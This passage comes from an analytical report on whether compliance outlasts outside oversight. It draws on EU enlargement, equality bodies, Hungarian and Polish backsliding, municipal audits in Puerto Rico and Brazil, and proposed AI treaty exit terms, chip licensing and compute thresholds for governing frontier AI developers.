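Later work casts doubt on the idea that fines displace social motives. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) tried to reproduce the Haifa result in an online survey, using short descriptions that recreated the main conditions of the original study. Fines reduced the lateness that respondents expected of themselves, with very little sign that social motives had weakened. When the fines ended, expected lateness returned to its original level. This counts against displacement, but it does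 not support the habit view either, since respondents ended up no more punctual than before. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment, and answering questions about an imaginary day-care centre gives nobody time to form a habit.

It is unclear how far either study applies to companies. The Haifa fine was small, detection was certain, and the parents' lateness burdened teachers they knew. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine would have this effect, and they can easily imagine a very large one stopping the lateness. Companies are used to treating penalties as costs, so they may start with less goodwill to lose.

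Displacement could still happen among the people who run the tests. An engineer who used to look for dangers that nobody had listed might stop once the job is to produce the documents a statute requires. Anthropic published a thinner document to satisfy SB 53 but kept its own policy alongside it, which is not what we would expect from displacement. The company weakened that policy a few months later, but competition explains the change at least as well as the new law does.

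## The view that domestic institutions decide what lasts

When a company runs a safety test out of habit, nobody in particular defends the test. If the chief executive proposes dropping it to match a rival's release date, it survives only if somebody objects and the company has to listen. Some political scientists think the same is true of imposed rules, and that an outside overseer has a lasting effect if it leaves behind domestic people and organizations that want to keep the rule and have the power to do so. They consider the most important of these to be a permanent domestic institution, such as a regulator with its own powers and budget.

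This view accepts much of the reasoning about enforcement but adds that the enforcer can change. In the earlier invented example, a developer could gain $20m by skipping a safety test, and began doing so nine months after the overseer lost its staff. Suppose instead that a domestic regulator had taken over, with a 25% chance of noticing a skipped test and the same $100m sanction. The expected sanction would stay at $25m, more than the $20m gain, so the developer would never profit from skipping the test, even though the regulator is only half as likely as the overseer was to notice.

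The first developer is only narrowly deterred, though. A rival that could gain $40m would still skip the test, and if its doing so raised the first developer's gain from skipping to $30m, the first developer would skip it too. To deter both, the regulator would need a 40% chance of detection or a sanction of $160m.

### Who at home would defend the rule

A government needs a reason to keep a rule once outsiders stop pressing for it. Xinyuan Dai, in *Why Comply?* (2005), looks for that reason in domestic politics. International agreements benefit some groups within a country and hurt others, and a government that wants to stay in office responds to both. In her game-theoretic model, a group's influence depends on its electoral leverage and on how well it can tell whether the government is complying.

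A much simplified example with invented numbers shows why information matters. A government is considering whether to let AI developers stop testing their models. Two million voters would turn against it if they knew, but each has only a 4% chance of finding out, so it expects to lose 80,000 votes. The developers will certainly know, and their campaign money is worth 100,000 votes, so the government lets them stop. If public inspection reports raised the voters' chance of finding out to 6%, the government would expect to lose 120,000 votes and would keep the tests. An overseer that never punished anyone could therefore still matter a great deal by publishing reports that inform voters.

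Many people gain from AI safety testing, but most are unorganised and few could judge a test result. Insurers and companies that build products on frontier models are better placed, but they also want to stay on good terms with the developers.

Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), argues that treaties work mainly through people inside the country. Ratification puts a subject on the political agenda, gives litigants a law to cite in domestic courts and gives campaigners a reason to organise. Simmons expects people to mobilise when they value the right and have a reasonable chance of winning it. Citizens of stable democracies usually have the right already, while citizens of stable autocracies have little chance of success. She found that ratification improved practices on average, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Other researchers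 have found little or no improvement after ratification, partly because governments with good records are more willing to ratify.

Litigation can preserve a rule on AI developers only if someone other than the departing overseer has the right to sue. The 2023 executive order, like most executive orders, included a clause denying that it created any right enforceable in court, so when Trump revoked it, no one could sue to enforce its requirements in the government's place.

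The political scientist Stephen Chaudoin objects that the groups that lose from a rule can also organise, in a working paper discussed in Duck of Minerva's *International institutions mobilize* (2013). *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai 2006) also models competing constituents and concludes that democratic institutions help compliance only under certain conditions. Chaudoin's objection seems particularly relevant to frontier AI, where a handful of wealthy companies bear most of the cost of compliance and the benefits are spread across everyone else.

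### What happened to EU law after countries joined

The eastward enlargement of the European Union provides a large test. Ten countries joined in May 2004, eight of them formerly communist. According to *Enlargement* (Chiva 2021), the EU required the post-communist candidates to write its 80,000 pages of law into their own before they joined, and the European Commission reported regularly on their progress. Once they were members, the EU could no longer threaten to keep them out. It still oversaw them, though, because the Commission could take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which could fine them. In the condition pS ≥ g, the chance of detection (p) stayed roughly the same while the sanction (S) became much smaller.

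Sedelmeier's *After conditionality* (2008) found that virtually all the new EU members complied better than virtually all the old ones during the new members' first four years, although many observers had expected compliance to fall. His *Post-Accession Compliance in the Enlarged European Union* (2009) tested whether this was only a delayed effect of the earlier pressure. If the new members were merely keeping laws they had already passed, their breaches should have clustered in directives that fell due after accession. But such directives made up, on average, 48% of the Commission's infringement decisions against the eight post-communist members, the same share as for the fifteen old members.

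Another possibility was that the new members feared a special safeguard clause, which allowed the Commission to act against them during their first three years. After the clause expired in May 2007, formal warnings to the eight countries fell to an average of 79% of the earlier yearly level, so Sedelmeier rejected this explanation too. His figures support that conclusion somewhat less than they appear to. Warnings to the old members fell further, to 58% of the earlier level, so the newcomers lost part of their lead, and warnings to Poland rose by 38%.

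Sedelmeier (2016), in *Compliance after conditionality*, offers an explanation that fits the institutional view. As candidates, the countries had created specialised administrative capacity for implementing EU law, which could keep working after they joined. Earlier entrants could adopt most EU law after joining. Spain, which entered on those terms in 1986, had one of the four worst compliance records between 2005 and 2009, but Sweden entered on similar terms in 1995 and did much better. Building capacity early may help, but it can't be the only route to good compliance.

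Infringement decisions also show only part of a state's conduct, because the Commission can more easily see whether a parliament has passed a law than whether anyone applies it. In *Capitalist diversity and compliance*, Ademmer (2018) summarises research which found that the new members did well at adopting EU law but struggled to apply it. An AI developer could likewise keep publishing a safety framework after the regulator's staff had left but quietly stop running the tests.

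The record on corruption is worse. Global Anticorruption Blog's *When Did EU Anticorruption Conditionality Work, and When Did It Fail?* describes a study of twelve applicant countries that made significant progress before joining and then tended to deteriorate substantially. Much of anti-corruption policy lay outside EU law, so the Commission had no ordinary way to take a backsliding member to court. The decline therefore supports the enforcement view at least as well as the institutional one. But some countries lost almost all their gains while others kept more, even though joining had reduced the EU's leverage over all of them. Domestic politics probably explains the difference.

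### Why some equality bodies survived

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change a rule, such as a coalition partner, an upper house or a president who can refuse to sign laws. Veto players can block reforms the EU wants, so political scientists had often treated them as an obstacle to EU influence. Sedelmeier (2012), in *Is europeanisation through conditionality sustainable?*, argues that they can also protect those reforms once they are adopted. This is a form of lock-in, in which a rule persists because repealing it is harder than keeping it.

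Chiva examined gender equality institutions in five of the new member states. These institutions suit the question because the EU required the same thing of every state, while governing parties disagreed about its merits. A 2002 directive required members to have a body promoting equal treatment by October 2005, seventeen months after the 2004 enlargement, and some of the new members had set one up early. But Chiva notes that the EU monitored and enforced its gender equality requirements loosely even before accession. Outside pressure therefore fell less here than in other areas, and domestic politics had probably mattered more from the start.

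Sedelmeier's explanation combines the governing parties' preferences with the presence of veto players. A government that liked the reform had no reason to undo it. If a later government did not like it, the reform's survival depended mainly on whether a veto player could block its repeal.

Poland shows how easily a government can abolish an institution that lacks such protection. In 2002 the cabinet issued a regulation setting out the powers of a government plenipotentiary for the equal status of women and men. In November 2005 a new conservative cabinet abolished the post by regulation, without needing parliament's consent, and moved its duties to the labour ministry. Polak's *State Feminism in Poland* treats the country's women's policy agencies as a case of "institutional unstickiness".

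Whether this counts as abolition depends on whether one follows the office or its duties, which may partly explain why scholars describe the wider record differently. Olga Avdeyeva, who studied ten post-communist members for *Defending Women's Rights in Europe*, concludes that governments did not abolish their equality bodies after joining. She credits coalitions between women's organisations and political parties, as well as governments' concern for their reputation. She gives more weight than Sedelmeier to the people who wanted the institutions and less to the rules for repealing them.

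Veto players make repeal less likely. In a simplified case, suppose repeal needs the consent of three of them, and each has an independent 50% chance of favouring it. All three will agree 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% if one minister can decide alone.

The same obstacles can also stop a country from adopting a rule it never had. Sedelmeier found that veto players could keep a country out of compliance where the EU's earlier pressure had failed. In *Post-accession compliance with EU gender equality legislation in post-communist new member states* (2009), a comparison of workplace equality law, he judged compliance good in Hungary, Lithuania and Slovenia but considerably worse in the Czech Republic, both before and after accession. Havelková found in *Effectiveness of Transposed EU Equality Law in the Czech Republic* (2006) that the country had adopted most of the required rules but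 had barely begun to apply or enforce them. President Václav Klaus later vetoed a general anti-discrimination law, and parliament did not override him until June 2009, five years after the country joined the EU.

Sedelmeier also found that reversing an earlier reform is easier than making up for one that never happened. A likely reason is that a government can close an office with a single decision, but building one requires money, staff and agreement on its powers.

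This gives some reason to establish an AI regulator before the original overseer leaves, while those who would block it are still under outside pressure. It also suggests a drawback to setting one up quickly. Because the AI Safety Institute had no statute of its own, the Commerce Department could rename it and change its priorities without asking Congress. US state AI laws are harder to undo this way, since a president cannot repeal them by executive order.

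### Hungary and Poland as the hardest cases

Hungary and Poland are the most serious challenge to the idea of lock-in, because courts protect other institutions, and a government that can take control of the courts may be able to undo much else. To join the EU, both countries had to have stable institutions that guaranteed democracy and the rule of law, and the Commission was satisfied that they did. *Backsliding in area of constitutional safeguards and independent institutions, corruption control* (Sitter, Batory and colleagues, 2017) examines what went wrong afterwards.

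In 2010 the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to replace the constitution without any other party's support. Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and chose the new ones. It also cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2012 that the lower retirement age was unlawful discrimination, but by then replacements held many of the vacated posts.

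In 2015, Poland's Law and Justice party won a majority too small to amend the constitution. The Constitutional Tribunal kept its formal powers throughout, but the party seated its own candidates in place of three judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected, and the government for a time refused to publish rulings it disliked.

In the example with three veto players, the 12.5% chance of repeal depends on their deciding independently. If one party controls all three, the chance goes back to 50%. An institution may therefore be formally well protected and still lose nearly all of that protection in one election, as happened in Hungary. In Poland, the governing party also needed the support of a sympathetic president, which it had.

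The EU's remaining powers did little at first to stop the governments of Hungary and Poland. A member state's voting rights could be suspended only after a unanimous finding by the other members, and the two governments promised to protect each other. After the October 2023 election, a new Polish coalition tried to undo the changes, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, sent key bills to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing them. Duda was now a veto player protecting the breach, much as Sedelmeier would have predicted.

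These cases don't refute his explanation, which never implied that veto players would survive a determined attempt to replace them. But they show how much the conclusion depends on when the study period ends. In Sedelmeier's data for 2005 to 2009, Hungary had one of the lowest numbers of infringement decisions in the EU, and in 2010 Fidesz won its two-thirds majority. According to The Loop's *Enlargement and the rise of endless conditionality*, existing members remember this backsliding and are likely to welcome continuing financial leverage over future members. That would mean keeping an outside overseer rather than trusting domestic institutions alone.

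### How an institution fails while its statute stands

A government that can't repeal a law can replace the people who apply it, as in Poland, or cut their budget. In late 2008, Ireland's government announced a 43% cut to the funding of the Equality Authority, which investigated discrimination. The authority's chief executive resigned, but the authority and the law remained. A dissertation by Wewerka (2017) compares equality bodies in Austria, Hungary and Ireland and considers the influence of policymakers, outside groups and earlier commitments. The bodies had similar responsibilities but developed in different directions, so the legal mandate alone was a poor guide to what each would do.

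A small cut in enforcement staff can make a breach profitable when the expected sanction is only just large enough to deter it. If the domestic regulator in the AI example has ten inspectors, each adding 2.5 percentage points to the chance of detection, losing two lowers the expected sanction to $20m, and the developer still has no reason to skip the test. Losing three lowers it to $17.5m, and skipping the test becomes profitable even though the statute and the maximum penalty have not changed. An AI regulator might lose that many inspectors without any political decision to cut them, because developers can pay its best technical staff far more than it can.

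Capture is harder to recognise, because a captured institution may be busy and well funded while applying the rule in the interests of those it is supposed to restrain. The European Student Think Tank's *De jure compliance, de facto resistance* (2026) argues that elites in countries seeking EU membership adopt formal reforms while keeping their hold on power, and recommends that the EU reward measurable results over new legislation. An AI regulator would be vulnerable to capture for more ordinary reasons. It may need developers to provide access to models, explain the results and lend it experts, and its officials may hope to work for those developers later.

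Governments can also combine institutions. At the start of 2021 Hungary dissolved its Equal Treatment Authority, which had opened in 2005, and gave its work to the parliamentary ombudsman's office, so someone was still formally responsible for every duty. To tell whether a merged body still does its job, an observer would need to know how many investigations it opens, how often it rules against powerful parties and how many of its posts are vacant.

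### Whether strong institutions cause compliance

Countries that build strong institutions may be the ones that wanted the rule anyway. If so, their wanting it explains both the institution and the compliance, and an overseer who insisted on the same institution in an unwilling country would get much less compliance. Downs and his co-authors raised the same objection about treaties.

Some of Sedelmeier's evidence fits this objection. In his comparison of workplace equality law, compliance did not change significantly when countries joined the EU. The countries with correct laws and strong enforcement bodies either could adjust without much difficulty or had strong social democratic governments working alongside women's organisations with expertise in EU law. It is quite possible that both groups would have made some of the same changes without the EU.

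An institution's effect is easiest to separate from its founders' wishes when people who oppose the rule later come to power. If the institution continues to apply the rule against them, their preferences can't explain why the rule survived. Sedelmeier's 2012 study examines this situation, but five countries can provide only a few such cases. Police oversight boards and the prosecutors who worked with Guatemala's international anti-corruption commission provide others. The comparison is harder to make for frontier AI developers, because a regulator would have to outlast a government that opposed it and keep finding breaches by companies with the money to fight back.

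## The view that durability must be built into exit terms and hardware

A domestic regulator survives only while later governments pay its staff and leave its powers alone. People who hold the fourth view want oversight that depends less on future goodwill. They would settle what happens after a withdrawal while the parties still agree, by writing exit terms that make leaving slow and disadvantageous and by building controls into the chips that train AI models. No treaty limits AI training yet, so this section relies on draft agreements, engineering assessments and comparisons with arms control.

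### What a state would have to do before leaving

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility.

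The treaty has no end date, so states cannot wait for it to expire, although unlimited treaties can still collapse, as the INF missile treaty did. A state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition common in arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the other parties ensure that it cannot train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. In practice, it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them, under the supervision of the treaty's governing council.

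A state that leaves can still face what the draft calls Protective Actions. If credible evidence shows that a former member is working towards superintelligence, the remaining members may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

Whether a departing state surrenders its chips matters more than how much notice it gives, because surrendering them lengthens its breakout time, the time it needs to do what the agreement forbade once it stops complying. A hypothetical state with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which many early reporting duties began, would take 116 days, or under 12 days with 100,000 chips. If the state kept its chips, the other members would have only days or months to react after the year's notice ended.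 If it gave them up, it would first have to obtain new ones and build somewhere to put them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time might be too short under their own treaty, because members keep their chips while they belong to it. A state that ignored the notice period could start a forbidden training run at once. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive design to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

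They also say their exit terms go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

### Why another proposal asks for only four months

Finke recommends a notice period of four months for a similar agreement because he is worried about a different danger. A country outside the treaty that was once far behind might acquire enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre for them. Members would then need to be free of the limit soon enough to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one frontier facility took only about four. A member that gave four months' notice when construction began would therefore be free by the time the outsider could start training, even if the outsider built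 that quickly.

A four-month notice period is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers had compared. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons required three months, its predecessor START six, and the Washington Naval Treaty two years.

A short notice period protects a member that fears an outsider, while a long one protects the remaining members from the one that leaves. Scher and colleagues expect the members to keep AI chips away from other countries and to disrupt dangerous projects there, whereas Finke assumes that members may be unable to predict or prevent an outsider's growth. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a party usually can't withdraw on its own from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the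 parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right.

Finke's proposal also fixes less in advance, because he doubts that governments could now agree on what would make it safe to relax the limit. Instead, they would set up a new organisation, which would have up to five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The member states would then decide whether to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke gives the states the last word because they may disagree with the experts about risk, and might refuse to join if the experts could overrule them.

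Like any fixed term, this one would let developers prepare for its last day. A member that wanted the limit to end could also obstruct the talks and then refuse an extension. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the restrictions continue if members fail to agree, and weakening the treaty requires the consent of every council member. This strong lock-in would hold even if the restrictions turned out to be unnecessary.

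### Whether a departing state would cooperate

States usually leave an arms agreement because they want to do what it forbids or fear that another state is about to. In either case, giving up their chips before leaving would defeat the purpose. Scher and colleagues describe the need for barriers to withdrawal but write, "In practice, this is challenging", and point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed.

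A departing state would therefore cooperate mainly out of fear of what the others might do to it. That threat could work against a small country that imports all its chips, but it is much less convincing against the United States or China, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. The draft also lets these two countries resist inspection while they are in the treaty. A surprise inspection needs the consent of everyone on the council, and both countries are among its first members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each of them run its own verification effort, with access to everything the treaty's technical staff collect.

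The surrender requirement might even encourage cheating before an exit. If a state expects to leave in three years and knows it will then lose every chip it has declared, it has an extra reason to hide some now.

Strict terms may also deter states from joining. Finke gives considerable weight to the freedom to leave, because governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most treaty subjects. He expects violations to become more likely if a treaty leaves too little room for this. Scher and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that states that stayed out wouldn't have much freedom either. They would struggle to buy AI chips and would face the same Protective Actions as former members, so a small country would give up little by accepting harsh exit terms. But this argument doesn't apply to the United States and China, since there would be no such treaty without them.

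### Chips that need permission to keep working

Some researchers would rather have the hardware enforce the limit, so that a state's willingness to cooperate matters less. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which a regulator issues a digital key that unlocks a set amount of computation. The chip tracks how much it has used and, when the allowance runs out, shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key.

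*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives an example of a licence that lets one particular chip run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At two billion cycles a second, that would last just under six days. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the regulator could deliver the licence key on physical media, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one design that would do this inside the chip. Thousands of tiny security blocks would each control circuitry the chip can't work without. Each block would check the regulator's signature on a new licence and reduce its allowance as the chip ran. When the allowance reached zero, the block would halt its circuitry and the chip would begin to make errors. This is a deadman's switch, like the pedal that stops a train when the driver's foot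 comes off it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes agreements based on verification from agreements based on rulesets. Under verification, a secure processor attached to each chip produces trustworthy records of how the owner has used it, but the chip never refuses a task. Under a ruleset, the processor blocks forbidden tasks, and the software containing the rules expires after a set period, for example three months. The chip then locks unless the governments in charge have signed an update or an extension. If the overseer disappeared, chips under verification would run indefinitely with nobody reading their records, while chips under a ruleset would lock when the rules expired.

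The table compares these controls with ordinary inspections and with a scheme in which several governments must approve each large training run. The last column gives Ansari's ratings from April 2026.

| Control | What happens if the overseer vanishes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres | Chips keep running and nobody checks them | Available now |
| Chips produce records of their use | Chips keep running and nobody reads the records | Needs research and development |
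| Chips need a renewed licence | Chips stop or slow when the licence runs out | Needs research and development |
| Several governments approve each large run | No new large run can start | Speculative |

A control that stops the machine could do a lot of damage if the overseer left by accident, because hospitals and businesses might rely on the same chips to run existing models. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback mode that would still allow small computations and approved uses, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. Without a fallback, a regulator worried about its own budget might issue ten-year licences to avoid a shutdown, and the control would then do almost nothing if the regulator closed.

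Licences also protect better against an overseer leaving than against it changing its mind. If the 2023 executive order had required chips that need a licence to run, the new administration would have inherited the power to issue those licences in January 2025. It could then have kept every chip running by issuing licences with no practical limit.

### Who holds the keys

Sharing the keys among several governments would make such a reversal harder. Scher and colleagues mention two ways. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, every new chip could require continuing approval from several countries, which would let a departing member's licences lapse. Their draft includes neither because they preferred to keep its means of deterrence to a minimum.

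Whether the chips keep running depends largely on how many signatures a renewal needs. Suppose five governments vote every three months on whether to renew the licences, and each independently has a 90% chance of signing. If all five must sign, a renewal succeeds 59% of the time, and the chips have only a 12% chance of running for a year without a shutdown. If three signatures are enough, that chance is about 97%. If one is enough, the licences will almost never lapse, but a departing state that holds a key can renew its own licences.

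Aarne and Petrie recognise both dangers. If every government must sign, any one of them can demand concessions by threatening to withhold its signature and shut down the others' chips. A government that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and leave its rivals without working ones. If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping some of its data centres on the old ones. They suggest requiring a majority for extensions, but point out that with only three key holders, two could act together against the third.

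Ansari regards the concentration of power as a political problem that better engineering can't solve. The IAEA can't switch off anyone's reactors remotely, but a remote off switch in the most advanced chips would give the few countries that make them leverage that importing countries are likely to reject.

Aarne and Petrie also have a less obvious doubt, which is that locked chips might make an agreement less stable. In their model, two rival powers each value continued cooperation at 1 and victory in an AI race at W. A race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and whoever breaks the agreement first has a probability q of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay as long as

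W × (1 − d) × q < 1

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement holds if the first to cheat has less than about a 74% chance of winning. If verification lets the other side notice quickly and respond, the cheater's chance might be only 60%, which makes cheating worth 0.81, less than cooperation. But if the other side's chips are locked and take months to free, the cheater's chance might be 85%, which makes cheating worth 1.15, more than cooperation.

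For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, if it dealt with the original risks. Its own danger is that everyone would still have unrestricted chips, so a collapse could turn into a race almost immediately. They describe the model as simplistic, and its results depend heavily on W. If victory is worth twice as much as cooperation, the limit on q falls from 74% to 56%. Still, the model shows a real drawback of durability, since a rule that no party can quickly abandon also constrains the parties that a cheat has betrayed.

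### How far the technology had got by 2026

Ansari rates chip-enforced licences and off-switches as needing research and development, which on his scale means they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Control of training runs by several governments is speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen if one of the key holders doesn't reply. He cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If serious work had begun when he published, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034.

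Earlier forecasts were more hopeful. In 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggested that, in the best case, a software-based version could reach both new chips and those already sold within 12 months, with a sturdier hardware version in two to four years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a more precise control, which would let a chip run only tasks that a verifier had individually approved, would take two to five years. It warns that the verifier might need substantial access to a developer's algorithms to do this.

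Some of the necessary technology exists. Nvidia's H100 can prove which software it started with, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock later. But Nvidia designed its protections for cloud computing, where the chip's owner is not trying to break them. A state that wanted to escape a treaty would have the chips and could probe them in a laboratory.

Ansari argues that the controls don't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. He adds that even a powerful state would struggle to alter thousands of chips, because tampering with them one at a time is slow. Relying on traces is sensible while inspections continue, but nobody will look for them after the inspectors leave, so a device meant to outlast its overseer has to meet a higher standard. The number of chips helps only if each one needs its own attack. A flaw planted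 at the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states, could affect a whole production run.

The delay also matters because governments can require these devices only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this may not last. Chips sold before the requirement would remain in use. An overseer who left in the next few years would have to rely on exit terms, inspections and whatever domestic institutions existed.

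### What happens to a limit that nobody updates

Even a control that worked perfectly could enforce an outdated rule. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If training efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a fixed limit L permits, after t years, a model that would at first have required

L × rᵗ

operations. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of 3 for r. At that rate, their limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit after two years what first took 9 × 10²⁴. At 6 times a year, it would permit what first took 36 × 10²⁴. The table adds a slower, invented rate and shows how long each would take to make the limit a hundred times looser in practice.

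| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ operations can do after two years | Time until the limit is 100 times looser |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | What first took 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | What first took 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | What first took 36 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |

The rule could therefore remain unchanged and be obeyed while the protection disappeared. Finke accepts that a limit on computation alone would not pause AI development. If the limit effectively loosened by a factor of 3 each year, it would already be 243 times looser at the end of his five-year period, before the members had to decide whether to relax it.

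Monitoring has the same problem. The size at which chip clusters need monitoring would also have to fall by a factor of three each year to give the same assurance. The threshold of 16 H100s would be down to a single chip after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

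Progress is also uneven. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Developers could also bypass a training limit entirely by using a large model trained before the limit to teach a smaller one, which would need far less computation to reach similar ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that companies have also improved models by having them reason for longer when they answer, which a training threshold may not capture. He wrote amid disputed reports that ever-larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, but his point about reasoning holds whether or not those reports were right.

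The EU's AI Act shows that a fixed threshold can become too strict as well as too loose. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As developers use more computation, more models cross the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Efficient models with the same abilities stay below it. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. The Act requires the European Commission to keep the criteria up to date but contains no formula for this, so updating the threshold depends on a working overseer.

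The parties could instead write a schedule into the treaty, or into the chips, that automatically cuts the limit to a third of its previous level each year. This would suit the fourth view well, but the parties would have to guess the rate of progress. If efficiency improved 6 times a year, the limit would be four times too loose after two years. If it improved only 1.5 times a year, the limit would be four times too strict, and there might be nobody left with the authority to correct it.

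Scher and colleagues would update the limit and also slow the progress that makes it outdated. Their treaty's technical staff would test new models and could change the thresholds, subject to the council's veto. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI training more efficient. The ban matters because a limit on computation fixes L but doesn't change r, which compounds. If a ban cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the limit would take more than 11 years, instead of about four, to become a hundred times looser.

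Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research, and the ban would be harder to check than a limit on chips. They suggest interviewing researchers, following where they work and placing auditors inside some organisations. This may be manageable, since they estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. But people would have to carry out these checks for as long as the ban lasts, so a limit that was supposed to survive without an overseer would still depend on one. Even then, a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would not withstand the discovery of a method that needed much less computation.

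## Whether conduct reverts when audits, inspections or prior approval stop

Auditors and inspectors regularly visit organisations, leave, and sometimes return to check, so researchers can test whether people follow a rule out of fear or out of habit. Exit terms and locked chips are harder to test, because nobody can yet try them in a real treaty.

The studies that follow are about mayors, employers, power plants and election officials, not AI developers. In most of them, the inspectors left a site, but the agency that sent them still existed and could return. Only the American voting case shows what happened when an overseer lost its power altogether.

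### Audits that mayors could see coming

Puerto Rico's government has routinely audited its municipalities since the 1950s and passes the findings to the media (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009, *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?*). Only some municipalities happen to be audited shortly before an election. In *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) used this difference in timing to test whether audits reduce corruption permanently. Their replication data cover 1987 to 2005.

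Corruption was considerably lower in municipalities audited before an election. But in later audits these municipalities were no less corrupt than the others, even though their mayors had won re-election more often. An earlier version of the study, *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption* (2011), offers an explanation. Voters can't watch a mayor directly, so they judge by past performance. A good audit result improves a mayor's reputation, which lets the mayor engage in more corruption in the next term.

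This result counts against the idea that good conduct becomes a habit, since cleaner government in one term did not carry over into the next. It is weaker evidence about what happens when auditors leave, because they never left. The main thing that varied was the penalty, since voters can punish a corrupt mayor only if they learn of the corruption before they vote.

### A lottery that kept mayors guessing

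In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each, examining the accounts and checking that the public works the municipality had paid for existed. Because the lottery sometimes picked the same place twice, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) could compare municipalities already audited with those facing their first audit in each round between July 2006 and March 2013.

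The municipalities that had been audited before had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption. This is an average over very different intervals, because a municipality's two audits could be up to about ten years apart.

The auditors also recorded mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored food. An earlier audit made no detectable difference to this. Conduct improved only where a mayor could be taken to court for it. If audits worked by giving town halls better routines, paperwork and storage should have improved too.

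Corruption also fell in municipalities the auditors had not visited, which habit can't explain. Each additional audited neighbour reduced it by 7.5% in municipalities with AM radio and by 10.4% in those with local television, but had no detectable effect in those without local media. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the overall reduction.

In a May 2009 experiment, the audit agency told 120 municipalities that a year later it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random. The announcement cut the share of purchasing processes involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

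Avis and colleagues see the lottery as an important difference from Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate audits. Brazilian mayors could work out their odds of being audited in any one lottery, which averaged 1.3%, but not how many lotteries there would be, because the government held as many as seven in some years and only one in others. Over a mayor's term, the risk of an audit ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. Mayors could therefore learn something about their risk from being audited or hearing of an audit in a neighboring municipality. Politicians in Puerto Rico, where audits had been routine for decades, probably learned very little from another one.

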